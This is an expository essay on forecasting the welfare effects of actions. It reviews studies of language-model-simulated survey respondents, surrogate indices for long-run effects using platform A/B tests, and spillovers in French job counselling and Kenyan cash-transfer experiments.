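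Another prompt, which had the models reason from a person's values and beliefs to their behaviour, reduced the error in 8 of the 9 combinations. It brought the overall error down to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, not much worse than the regressions. But its effect on realism was mixed, so someone selecting prompts by realism would not reliably have picked it. The models could evidently do better than they did with the basic prompt, but only the experiment's results showed which prompt achieved this.

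A model's realism in a country was also a poor predictor of how accurately it forecast effects there. Across countries, errors on answers and errors on effects had a rank correlation of only 0.10. Li and Ji found that differences between countries accounted for about 1% of the variation in errors on answers but 12% to 16% of the variation in errors on effects. A model can therefore describe people about equally well everywhere and still forecast their responses much better in some countries than in others. Two further climate experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent link between realism and accurate forecasts of effects.

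Li and Ji fitted a separate regression to each experimental group, using data from people who had already received the interventions. A system considering an untried action has no such data, and a regression could not forecast the action's effect without them. The gap between 4 and 9 points therefore shows how valuable results from the same experiment are, not that regressions are better at forecasting new actions.

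Each group had only about 80 people per country on average, and individual answers varied enough that chance alone could put a measured effect off by 3 or 4 points. That could explain much of the regressions' error but far less of the language models'. All three language models were small or old, and Li and Ji did not train them for the task, so larger or newer models might do better. The results come only from climate psychology.

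### Attitudes and behaviour

The models made their largest errors when predicting action. Under the basic prompt, their predictions for an individual were off by 15 to 18 points on beliefs and policy views but by more than 40 points on the tree-planting task, where their errors in predicting average effects were also largest.

This may be partly because the models inferred behaviour from attitudes. Belief in climate change correlated only weakly with action among the real participants (0.11), but more strongly in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers (0.39). When Li and Ji rewrote interventions to argue against climate action, the model's predicted effects on belief and policy support generally fell, as they should, but its predicted effects on action moved in no consistent direction.

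This cannot be the whole explanation. The prompt about values raised the correlation to 0.75 but produced the most accurate effects overall. Telling the model to infer attitudes and behaviour independently increased its errors in predicting action for all three interventions that Li and Ji tried. They conclude that the models also fail to capture how a particular intervention leads people to act.

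This is a serious weakness for a system that maximises aggregate welfare, because a vaccination campaign or a job programme improves lives mainly through what people do. A model that forecasts changes of opinion well could still be badly wrong about how many people will go to the clinic.

### More detail about each person

A longer profile might help if a short one is not enough. A digital twin is a language model set up to imitate one person. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of a representative panel of Americans by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to 500 questions. They then ran 19 studies on the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes in all.

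The twins' answers correlated with those of their human counterparts at about 0.20 on average. Their average answers were off by 0.35 standard deviations, and Peng and colleagues calculate that surveying roughly ten real people would give an equally accurate average. The long profiles made it easier to tell people apart than age, income and other demographic facts did, but they did not make the averages more accurate. The twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, so even one rich country includes people unlike those in the data.

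Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, found a similar pattern across countries. Wang used two small open models to simulate respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries, and compared real and simulated answers to 42 questions. When the profiles contained only gender, age and year of birth, the simulated country averages were unrelated to the real ones (median correlation −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52. Adding education, income, political views and other details did not consistently raise it further.

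The models seem to have made one prediction from each country's name and applied it to everyone there. Within countries, the median correlation between simulated and real answers was at most 0.03 in the main tests. On a subset of 22 questions, it rose to 0.08 when the prompt labelled the two ends of the answer scale in words, still far below the 0.21 that a regression on five demographic facts reached. This is a problem for transport because the formula depends on differences between kinds of people, which the models hardly captured within a country.

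Wang estimated the level of each country's answers more accurately with a much cruder method, averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries. The typical error was about 6% of the length of the scale, compared with 18% for the better model. This method needs real surveys from those neighbours, so it would not help with a region that nobody has surveyed.

### Exaggerated differences between groups

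Models can also overstate the differences between groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked four language models to predict Americans' social attitudes and the values of people in 63 countries. They compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits. On the American questions, the best model matched the table, which was right 59% of the time. On the questions about values across countries, the table was right about 39% of the time, and the models trailed it by 11 to 22 percentage points.

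Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks in the American data, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. Chen and colleagues compared the share of each group holding a view and found that the models inflated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four. The larger models' answers were at least as stereotyped as the smallest one's, so using a bigger model may not be enough to fix this.

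Chen and colleagues measured gaps in attitudes, and nobody knows whether the same models would exaggerate gaps in treatment effects as much. If they did, their forecasts for populations with a different mix of people would be badly wrong. In the job programme, the true effects are 0.6 SD for people with secondary schooling and 0.1 SD for people without it. A model that doubled this gap but still got the experiment's average of 0.5 SD right would put the effects at 0.7 and −0.3 SD. It would then forecast a loss of 0.1 SD for the new district instead of a gain of 0.2 SD. The system would reject a programme that helps people, and checking the model's average for the original population would not reveal the mistake.

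### People who are rare in the training data

The models' weakness on values across countries raises the question of how well they predict the answers of people who appear little in their training data. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, using an election survey in Taiwan. They gave three language models each respondent's answers to 28 questions and had them predict the answers to 14 others. The best model was right 52% of the time. A random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, was right 58% of the time after training on about 960 respondents to the same survey.

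That gap is small for a model that had seen no one's answers to the questions it had to predict. But the language models averaged 23%, compared with 56% for the random forest, when predicting where respondents stood between independence and unification with China. The question is central to Taiwanese politics and has no direct Western counterpart. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training led the models to hedge on such a sensitive subject, so a lack of knowledge about Taiwan may not be the only cause of the low score.

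Errors in forecasts of well-being matter most directly, because well-being is what the system adds up. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with conventional statistical models on data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. The language models reproduced some broad patterns in life satisfaction, but they did worse than the conventional models and made their largest errors in underrepresented settings. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), gives income and health as examples of these patterns and links lower accuracy in a country to sparse coverage of that country in the training data.

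Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude from controlled experiments that the models rely on associations between words rather than an understanding of well-being. That would help to explain the pattern. If a model predicts satisfaction from what people usually write about income or health, it will do best for groups that write a lot about their lives in languages it has learned well, and subsistence farmers are unlikely to be one of those groups.

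These results concern how satisfied people are, not how much an action would change their satisfaction. Li and Ji found that errors in predicting the two need not go together. Better prompts made simulated answers more realistic, but less so for countries with less internet access or lower proficiency in English. They found no such pattern in the accuracy of predicted effects. Forecasts of effects are therefore not necessarily worst in the poorest countries, and lifelike simulated people are not a good reason to trust such forecasts in a rich one.

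### Training on past experiments

Most of these studies used general-purpose models without further training. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked whether training models on the results of past experiments would improve their predictions. They assembled SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments. They trained two small open models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40, whose questions and treatments the models had not seen in training.

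The test measured, roughly, how far the predicted answers in each experimental group would have to move along the scale to match the spread of real answers. Training reduced this distance by 26%, from 0.205 to 0.151, for the better model, a version of Qwen2.5-14B. Before training, the model had done no better than spreading its answers evenly over the scale. Afterwards it beat GPT-4o, a much stronger general model, and had closed about two thirds of the gap to 0.125, the best score that Kolluri and colleagues thought the data allowed.

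This is good evidence that lessons from some experiments carry over to others. It is weaker evidence about treatment effects, which Kolluri and colleagues did not score. Perfect predictions of the answers in both the treated and untreated groups would also give the right effect, but Li and Ji's results show that smaller improvements in predicting answers can leave the predicted effect less accurate than before. All the participants were also American, so the test did not cover new kinds of people.

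Learning worked best when the new case was close to the old ones. In a separate test, Kolluri and colleagues trained a model on some of the treatments in each study and had it predict answers under the others. The distance between predicted and real answers fell by 71%, making the predictions as accurate as another sample of real people. For new outcomes within the same studies, it fell by 49%. A system that has tried four versions of a job programme in a district might forecast a fifth quite well, but that experience would help much less in forecasting a different programme among herders.

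### Whether group averages are enough

A system that maximises total welfare does not need accurate predictions about individuals, because the total effect on a group is the average effect multiplied by the number of people. If it forecasts a gain of 0.2 SD for each of two people, and one gains 0.4 SD while the other gains nothing, the forecast total is still right. A correlation of 0.20 between people and their digital twins is therefore no reason by itself to reject forecasts for whole groups. Ashokkumar and colleagues' simulations ranked average effects well in American survey experiments without having to predict any particular person's answers.

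Models that predict individuals poorly can still reproduce some features of groups. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) used four language models to simulate Europeans' attitudes to AI. Several simulated samples preserved much of the ordering of age and education groups, and some reproduced real differences between countries. But a sample that ordered the groups correctly could still get the levels wrong, and the results varied with the model and the question. Chen and colleagues likewise found that models reproduced the overall distribution of answers far better than they predicted individuals' answers, especially when asked for the whole distribution at once.

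A single average is not enough, however, if the system can choose whom to treat. Suppose a programme raises the welfare of 500 people by 0.5 SD each and lowers that of another 500 by 0.3 SD each. Treating everyone raises total welfare by 100 SD, while treating only those who gain raises it by 250 SD. The system therefore needs to know which kinds of people gain, but the models in Wang's and Chen's studies either missed the differences between kinds of people or exaggerated them.

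An average can also mislead when it measures something other than welfare, such as income. An extra $100 a year probably does more for a household living on $1,000 than for one living on $50,000. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, the money does nearly 50 times as much for the poorer household. A system can therefore learn little about the gain in welfare from the average gain in income unless it also knows who receives the money. Simulated populations are a poor guide to this because they vary too little. The twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, which would leave too few people at the bottom, where a loss or a gain may matter most.

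In principle, many decisions require only the average effect on each relevant kind of person. Nobody has yet shown that language models can reliably estimate these averages for people unlike those in the data. An error in a group's average applies to everyone in the group, so adding more people does not remove it.

The most direct remedy is to collect a little data from the people affected. Li and Ji recommend checking simulated effects against experiments in similar settings or small pilots among real people. Kolluri and colleagues found that data from 10% of a study's participants gave most of the available improvement in predicting the rest. In the job programme, a trial with a few hundred herders would provide an estimate of *x* and considerably narrow the range of 0.02 to 0.32 SD. Such a trial is possible only if researchers can reach the people now and the effects appear before the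 system has to decide.

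## Forecasting long-run effects from early results

A job programme might raise its participants' welfare in the first year and lower it in the tenth. A system that has to choose now must forecast the late effect from what researchers can measure early. Cancer researchers often use tumour size to predict survival in the same way. Statisticians call an early measurement used like this a surrogate. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combined several surrogates, such as employment and earnings soon after a programme, into one forecast of its long-run effect. Many technology companies now use versions of this method.

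### How a surrogate index works

The method needs two sets of data. The first is a set of old records that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome for the same people, though they need not show who took part in any programme. The second comes from a new experiment that assigns the programme at random and records the early measurements, but its late outcomes have not happened yet. For example, the early measurement could be the number of months a person works in the first year, and the late outcome could be that person's welfare ten years later.

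1. The system uses the old records to learn how months worked predict later welfare. Say that people who worked one month more in the first year were 0.05 SD better off ten years later.
2. It applies this rule to everyone in the new experiment. Participants worked 8 months on average and the control group worked 4.
3. It subtracts the control group's average prediction from the participants' average prediction. The forecast effect is 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 SD.

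In general,

forecast long-run effect = average of μ(S) with the action − average of μ(S) without it

where S stands for a person's early measurements and μ(S), the surrogate index, is the late outcome that the old records predict for someone with those measurements. In practice, S can include many measurements, and the prediction can also use traits such as age and schooling.

The new experiment is randomised, so the four-month difference is an effect of the programme. The 0.05 SD per month may not be an effect of working, because nothing comparable to randomisation guarantees that it is.

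### Two assumptions and how they fail

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind the method. The first, surrogacy, is that once we know a person's early measurements and background traits, knowing whether they took part in the programme doesn't help us predict their late outcome. The programme must therefore affect that outcome only through what researchers measured early. The second, comparability, is that early measurements and late outcomes are related in the same way in the old records and the new experiment.

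Surrogacy fails if the programme also affects people in a way that nobody measured. Suppose it places its participants in quarries, where dust slowly damages their lungs, while most workers in the old records had safer jobs. If the damage lowers their welfare after ten years by 0.30 SD, the true effect is

0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 SD

but the forecast is still +0.20 SD. For 1,000 participants, the system would expect a gain of 200 units and cause a loss of 100. Enrolling more people would only make the wrong forecast more precise. Hung and Chen point out that data of this kind cannot reveal such an effect, because no one in them has both a known treatment and a known late outcome. A breathing test in the first year might reveal it, but only if the damage starts early and someone thinks of testing for it.

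Comparability can fail because conditions change over time. If the old records come from a period when a first job usually led to a better one, forecasts based on them will overstate what a month of work is worth in a period when such promotions are rare.

A hidden trait can break both assumptions. Healthy people, for example, tend to work more months and to be better off ten years later whether or not they work. If work itself accounts for only 0.02 of the 0.05 SD, the programme's effect through employment is 0.08 SD instead of 0.20. Hung and Chen propose a correction that uses indirect signs of the hidden trait, such as test scores from before a training programme and surveys taken after it. In data from Job Corps, an American job-training programme, the corrected estimates came close to the experimental results where the standard index was biased. But their method also assumes that the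 programme works only through the early measurements, so it would not detect the quarry dust.

*Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes another error, which arises when people in the old records received additional help after the early measurements. The index attributes the benefits of that help to the early measurements. If people who found work quickly were also more likely to receive training later, the system will overestimate the long-run benefits of a new programme that finds people work but offers no later training.

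### Job programmes and development projects

Researchers can test the method on old experiments whose late results are now known. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) uses California's GAIN experiment, which offered job assistance to welfare recipients in the 1980s, to test forecasts of its effect on employment in the final year of the data. One forecast assumed that the average effect over the first 32 quarters would continue, and it fell outside the 95% confidence interval for the actual effect. A surrogate index came closer. It was more accurate with 32 quarters of data than with 16, and when it used records of earnings and welfare payments as well as employment. This supports combining many early measurements, but 32 quarters is eight years, a long time to wait before deciding.

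Development programmes are closer to the choices a welfare-maximising system might face. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) compared surrogate estimates with the late results of nine randomised trials in development economics. The estimates were too low on average across several ways of building the index. A system that trusted them would tend to undervalue lasting benefits. If people in the old data had received later help that went unrecorded, however, the system would expect too much. Because the errors can go in either direction, no single correction can fix every surrogate forecast.

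### Evidence from online platforms

Online platforms have far more experience of comparing early and late effects. Those with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). Most of these experiments last two weeks or less, although the companies care about results over several months or a year. The paper grew out of a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities discussed how to address this mismatch.

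Most of the experts thought that an effect rarely changes sign between the short run and the long run. Microsoft researchers, for example, could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect in one direction later became significant in the other. The experts added that published work probably exaggerates how often reversals happen, because surprising cases are more interesting. However, platforms usually stop tests early when the effects are very large, so the tests that run for a long time are not a fair sample. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, so the claim that reversals are rare relies heavily on the experts' experience.

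The most detailed public figures come from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined 1,098 altered versions of the company's recommendation system. They used the first 14 days of data to forecast each version's effect over 63 days, then compared the launch decisions Netflix would have made from the forecasts with those it would have made from the full results. The decisions matched about 95% of the time.

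Most versions had no detectable effect, which makes 95% agreement easier to reach. Of the versions the forecast favoured, 79% also earned a launch on the two-month results, but the forecast favoured only 65% of all the versions that earned one. Suppose that 10 in every 100 versions deserved a launch. The forecast would find six or seven of them and wrongly add one or two others, so its decisions would differ from the two-month results in about 5 cases. This matches the reported 95%, but a company that launched nothing would agree with the two-month results in 90 cases.

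The test was also fairly easy. The two-month outcome that Zhang and colleagues were trying to predict was an average over all 63 days, and the 14 days used for the forecast made up 22% of it. Still, the forecast never favoured a version that proved significantly harmful at two months.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the shorter tests are worthwhile despite their errors. Netflix would need to run about 53% more tests to make up for the good versions it missed, and two-week tests could let it run up to four times as many. This reasoning suits a company that tries many small changes and can reverse them, but it is much less reassuring for a system choosing a job programme that will affect a district for decades, because the system might make that choice only once.

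### Early gains that become losses

Sigerson and colleagues identify three areas where long-run effects more often reverse early results: changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and pricing. A game company that pushes players to spend more may raise revenue at first and then lose it as players leave. Airbnb has found that a short pricing experiment can give the wrong sign for the long-run effect.

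In one experiment, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer "quality terms", the parts of the ranking formula that reward good content or push down bad content such as clickbait. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that after one month these users were more active than others by most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. A surrogate index would probably have forecast a gain, because in the old records it relies on, people who are active one month usually remain active later. Those records would not reflect the effect of the new feed, which was slowly driving people away.

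Changes that improve quality can reduce usage at first but increase it later. When YouTube reduced the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. When Facebook cut back on notifications, users spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

Reversals like these can happen when the early measurement counts something that people do not value. Microsoft deliberately showed some users of its search engine, Bing, worse results. These users put more effort into refining their searches, which could look like greater interest, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A welfare-maximising system could make the same mistake if it judged a clinic by its number of visits, since patients also return when the first treatment did not work.

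Searching for actions with high forecasts makes such errors more likely, since some actions score well only because the forecast is wrong. One expert at the workshop gave a simple example. In past experiments, users who were active after 7 days also tended to be active after 60. A platform could raise activity on day 7 by sending everyone a notification that day, but activity on day 7 would then be a poor guide to activity on day 60. Sigerson and colleagues report general agreement that an index works well only for the kind of experiment it came from. A system looking for new ways to improve people's lives would often be considering actions unlike those in past experiments.

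### Effects that grow or fade

Even when an early result correctly shows the direction of an effect, the size of the effect can change a great deal later. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 21-month experiment that varied the number of adverts heard by almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an American internet radio service. More adverts led people to listen less, but the effect took 12 to 15 months to settle because listeners needed time to notice the change and alter their habits. By the end, the effect was about three times as large as in the first month.

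Other effects shrink over time. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Pinterest experiment with notification badges in which the rise in daily users fell from 7% to 2.5%. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes an experiment with podcast recommendations on Spotify. Large effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared. A system that tripled every early result based on the Pandora experiment would have forecast a 21% rise at Pinterest, more than eight times the later figure.

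An action's effects can also stabilise at different speeds. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening took more than a year to stabilise, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months.

Total welfare covers people's whole lives, so it depends heavily on how long an effect lasts. Suppose the job programme raises a participant's welfare by 0.5 SD in the first year. If 95% of the gain survives from each year to the next, the total over 40 years is about 8.7 SD-years, where one SD-year is a gain of one SD for one year. If only 80% survives, the total is 2.5. The second-year gains would be 0.475 and 0.40 SD. An experiment that put half of 1,000 people on the programme would have a standard error of about 0.06 SD, so a single second-year measurement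 could hardly distinguish between gains only 0.075 SD apart. By the sixth year the gains would be 0.39 and 0.16 SD, and the experiment could probably distinguish between them.

### Errors learned from old records

The Pandora experiment also shows how misleading old records can be. Goli and colleagues took the 18 million listeners whose advertising the experiment had not changed, and used several standard statistical methods to estimate the effect of adverts from their data. They then compared these estimates with the experimental result.

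| Method | Effect of one more advert per hour on listening time |
|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and earlier behaviour | −6.3% |
| Comparison based on how advertising varied by region and age group | −11.5% |

The more careful methods had larger errors than the simplest one. Following the same people over time was also inaccurate, giving −6.6%, compared with −2.3% in the experiment for similar listeners. One likely reason is that advertisers limited how often a person could hear the same advert. People who listened for many hours used up the available adverts, so longer listening led to a lower rate of adverts, while a lower rate of adverts also led to longer listening.

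The old records suggested that more adverts would reduce the number of paid subscribers, but in the experiment more adverts increased it, presumably because people paid to avoid the adverts.

Goli and colleagues tested ordinary estimates from past behaviour, not a surrogate index, but their result is relevant because an index usually learns from past behaviour too. The workshop experts agreed that they should expect this kind of bias on platforms, where people with more free time are more active both now and later. However, two of the organisations reported that forecasts from records of past behaviour still led to much the same launch decisions as the late results. As with the inflated forecasts from simulated respondents, the bias matters more when a system must weigh one group's gain against another's loss.

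A system may also fail to notice that its forecast is biased. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, analysed an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The surrogate index was off by 24.9%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 7.2% of the time. A statistical test for this problem detected it in just 11% of repeated trials, though the test did detect a similar problem in an experiment with 14 million users. The test compares the index with an estimate that uses some observed long-run outcomes, so a system cannot run it if it must decide before any of those outcomes have arrived.

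Past experiments are a better source than past behaviour. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash to learn how effects in the first 20 days relate to the effect on day 55. The paper reports that the company's data violated both surrogacy and comparability. Its method instead looks for past experiments whose early effects resembled those of the new one and predicts that the new effect will develop similarly. This method performed better than surrogate methods restricted to the same summary data.

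This approach would be attractive for a system that maximises welfare because nobody has to list every path by which an action works. If earlier job programmes also led to lung damage, their late results would include it. But the system would need many similar programmes that researchers had followed for the full length of its forecast. Sigerson and colleagues say that even many platforms have too few long experiments to learn from, although those experiments need only last months. They conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment for checking a surrogate.

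Choosing actions by early results alone can also be wasted effort. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) examines two ways a company could choose whom to treat, using either revenue from the first one to six months or a surrogate index for revenue over 18 months. Choosing people by early revenue did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

### From engagement to welfare

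The platform evidence covers months or at most a few years, and its outcomes are mainly activity and revenue. People can spend more time on a service that makes their lives worse, so a system that forecasts these outcomes well may still be unable to forecast welfare.

Platforms that have measured well-being have usually been unable to detect an effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD after one to six months. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with a new ranking system and a group that had not had it for six months. But if the survey compared two equal groups, its standard error would have been about 0.006 SD, so an average loss of 0.003 SD could easily have gone undetected. Across a million people, that loss would total 3,000 units, six times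 the benefit of the job programme in its original district.

A system would also have little data on long-run welfare to learn from. To build an index that predicts welfare after 30 years, it would need records of people whose early measurements were taken 30 years ago, when they lived under different conditions. No suitable records exist for effects centuries ahead.

### Forecasts of whole societies

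Some late effects change a whole society instead of a group of participants. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues ran two tournaments to test how well experts can predict such changes. They gave social scientists past data on life satisfaction, political polarisation, racial bias and several other measures, and asked for monthly forecasts for the next year. The first tournament drew 359 forecasts from 86 teams. Six months later, 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts in the second, where earlier entrants could update their predictions using new data.

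On average, the scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as predicting that a measure will return to its past average, stay near its latest value, or continue along a straight line. They also did no better than the pooled forecasts of 802 members of the public.

Teams of scientists were more accurate if they had expertise in the subject, worked across disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data. DellaVigna and Vivalt, however, found that knowing a field did not help people to forecast its experiments.

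These tournaments tested how well people forecast events. They did not test AI systems or forecasts of the effects of actions, so they do not prove that nobody can forecast long-run effects. They do show that a detailed account of how society works may predict no better than a straight-line extrapolation, even over a single year. This is a reason to doubt the forecasts of any system that relies on such an account to trace an action's effects.

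Forecasts can become less accurate as the horizon lengthens. If average life satisfaction moves by an unpredictable 0.01 SD each month, independently of earlier months, the typical error of the best possible forecast grows with the square root of time, from about 0.035 SD after one year to 0.11 SD after ten. Errors in forecasting an action's effects may grow differently, because movements that would have happened without the action cancel out, while the effect itself can grow or fade independently of them.

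Long-range forecasts by AI systems are also slow to check. Today's language models are much less than ten years old, so none of their ten-year forecasts can be checked yet. Researchers could instead train a model only on text from before some past date and ask it about the following decade, but they would have to make sure no later results had leaked into the training data. Delay is also a problem for systems that learn from reward, because the reward for a choice may arrive long after training has ended.

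The system lacks even early results for unseen people. Participants in a job programme can report how many months they worked, but nobody collects reports from tenants whose rents rise because of the programme. The system could instead use figures for whole districts, such as average rents in the first year. It would need old records that track early rents and later welfare in many districts, and it would have to assume that the programme affects tenants only through their rents.

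## Effects that spread to people the action was not aimed at

A spillover is an effect on someone the action did not target, such as when a job programme raises the rent of a tenant who never took part. Spillovers are hard to forecast because most experiments assume there are none. Comparing treated with untreated people gives the right answer only if the programme does not affect the untreated people. Statisticians call it interference when this assumption fails.

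### How a programme that creates no jobs can pass a test

Suppose a town has 1,000 job seekers and 400 vacancies, and employers fill every vacancy whatever happens. A programme then helps 500 randomly chosen job seekers write better applications.

| Group | Job seekers | Found work | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if there were no programme | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| People the programme helped | 500 | 250 | 50% |
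| People it did not help | 500 | 150 | 30% |

An experiment would compare 50% with 30% and report an effect of 20 percentage points, or 100 extra jobs among the 500 people helped. But the programme created no jobs. It moved 50 of them from one half of the job seekers to the other. In general,

measured effect = effect on treated people − effect on untreated people

which here is 10 − (−10) = 20 points. The experiment doubles the true gain to the people helped and leaves out the loss to everyone else. If a ministry then helped all 1,000 job seekers, it would expect 200 more jobs and get none.

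The error goes the other way when untreated people benefit. A vaccine that stops an infection from spreading also protects the unvaccinated neighbours of vaccinated people, so comparing the two groups understates the vaccine's effect.

### Randomising whole areas

Researchers can measure these spillovers by randomising twice. They first randomly decide what share of people in each area will get the programme, leaving some areas out. They then randomly choose who gets it within each of the other areas. People in the areas left out show how people fare when nobody receives the programme. The difference between them and untreated people in the other areas is the spillover, and the difference between them and treated people is the true effect on those treated. Varying the share also shows whether spillovers grow as the programme expands.

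This design needs many areas. People in the same town share a local economy, so adding more of them improves the estimate only slowly. The design also fails if effects spread from one area to another.

### Job counselling in France

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used this design to study a French programme for young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. Private agencies gave them intensive counselling and earned most of their fee only if a client found a lasting job and kept it. The researchers randomly assigned 235 local labour markets to groups in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers would be offered counselling. The main results cover 11,806 people who had not reported having a job at the start.

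After eight months, people with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than people in the same areas without one. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have long-term work than job seekers in areas with no programme. Compared with having no programme, an offer made a person only about 0.3 points more likely to have long-term work, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

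Many people turned the counselling down. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, points out in its summary that these people faced the extra competition without any help, which offset part of the gain to those who enrolled.

Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 people who received counselling, 36 found long-term work because of it, while 48 of the 2,300 others in the same areas lost out on such work. Simply comparing the two groups would have suggested a gain of 57 jobs instead of a net loss of 12. The net loss is uncertain, because the programme would break even if it lowered the others' chances by 1.6 percentage points (36 ÷ 2,300), and the estimate of 2.1 points has a standard error of 1.3. The researchers warn against taking this figure too seriously, but they could not rule out that the programme had no net benefit. The gains to participants had also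 disappeared after 12 months, so at best the programme helped some people find work sooner.

The harm was concentrated in areas of high unemployment during the recession that began in 2008, where people without an offer were 7.7 points less likely to have long-term work. Elsewhere the estimated loss was 0.9 points and could have been due to chance. This fits the researchers' explanation that employers did not create enough new jobs to match the extra job searching. But the losses also fell mainly on men, which the researchers had not expected and could not firmly explain. An AI system that reasoned from the same theory would probably not have predicted this either.

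The experiment could not show whether losses grew with the share of people treated. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so treating 75% of them instead of 25% raised the treated share of all young job seekers by less than 10 percentage points. The researchers also had no data on ineligible people who may have competed for the same jobs. If 48 lost jobs were spread over a million such people, each person's chance of work would fall by about 0.005 percentage points, too little for an experiment of this kind to detect.

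### Cash transfers in Kenya

A cash programme in rural Kenya also benefited people who were left out of it. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied the programme in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*. The charity GiveDirectly paid about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in an area of 653 villages. The researchers randomly assigned groups of neighbouring villages so that two thirds of the villages received cash in some groups and one third in others. In the villages chosen, every household with a thatched roof qualified, about a third of the total. At the programme's peak, the payments amounted to more than 15% of those villages' annual economic output.

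The table shows the effects about a year and a half after the payments began. The amounts are in dollars per household per year, adjusted for local prices. Each transfer was worth $1,871 in the same adjusted dollars.

| Outcome | Simple comparison of villages with and without cash | Effect on recipients or their villages | Effect on non-recipients or villages without cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household spending | +294 | +339 | +335 |
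| Business revenue | −30 | +322 | +237 |

Households that received nothing were spending about 13% more than they would have without the programme, almost the same increase as among recipients. They showed no sign of having borrowed, run down their savings or received much of the cash from neighbours. Most of their extra income came from wages. Recipients spent their money locally, and businesses with more customers paid their workers more. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, so inflation did not cancel the gains.

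Simply comparing villages that received cash with those that didn't would have missed the effect on businesses. The difference of −$30 is well within chance error. It is small because revenue rose in both groups, by 65% in villages with cash and 48% in villages without it. The average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages, so money moved easily between them. To detect this movement, Egger and colleagues related each household's spending to the amount of cash that had arrived nearby.

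The study area had about 65,000 households, so non-recipients outnumbered recipients by more than five to one. If the average gains in the table apply to every household, non-recipients spent about $18 million more per year and recipients less than $4 million more, so about five sixths of the gain at the time of the survey went to people the programme had not targeted. The estimate for non-recipients is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly $95 to $575 per household. Recipients had also probably spent much of their transfer before the survey.

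The result has other limits. Donors outside the area paid for the transfers, whereas a government that taxed the same villages to fund them would also have reduced spending there. An effect that was equal across the whole study area would not have shown up in the comparison. One of the researchers co-founded GiveDirectly and chaired its board. The table reports spending, not welfare. Asset inequality within villages rose slightly, which could make people feel worse off if they compare themselves with their neighbours.

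### Why bystanders lost in one place and gained in the other

The French counselling helped some job seekers compete for jobs but gave employers little reason to hire more people. The Kenyan cash gave businesses more customers, and many could serve them without expanding. The average non-farm business had only 1.9 customers an hour. Egger and colleagues call this spare capacity a plausible but speculative explanation.

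Idle resources probably allowed output to rise in Kenya, but in France displacement was worst where many people were out of work. A system that had learned from Kenya to expect good spillovers in a slack economy would have made its worst mistakes in the French towns with the fewest jobs. To forecast spillovers, it needs information about what the action adds to the economy and who competes with the people it helps.

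Even programmes of the same type can differ in how they affect people outside them. Crépon and colleagues cite a study of a British job programme that found no significant effect on untreated young people, and a Danish study that found hints of substantial harm.

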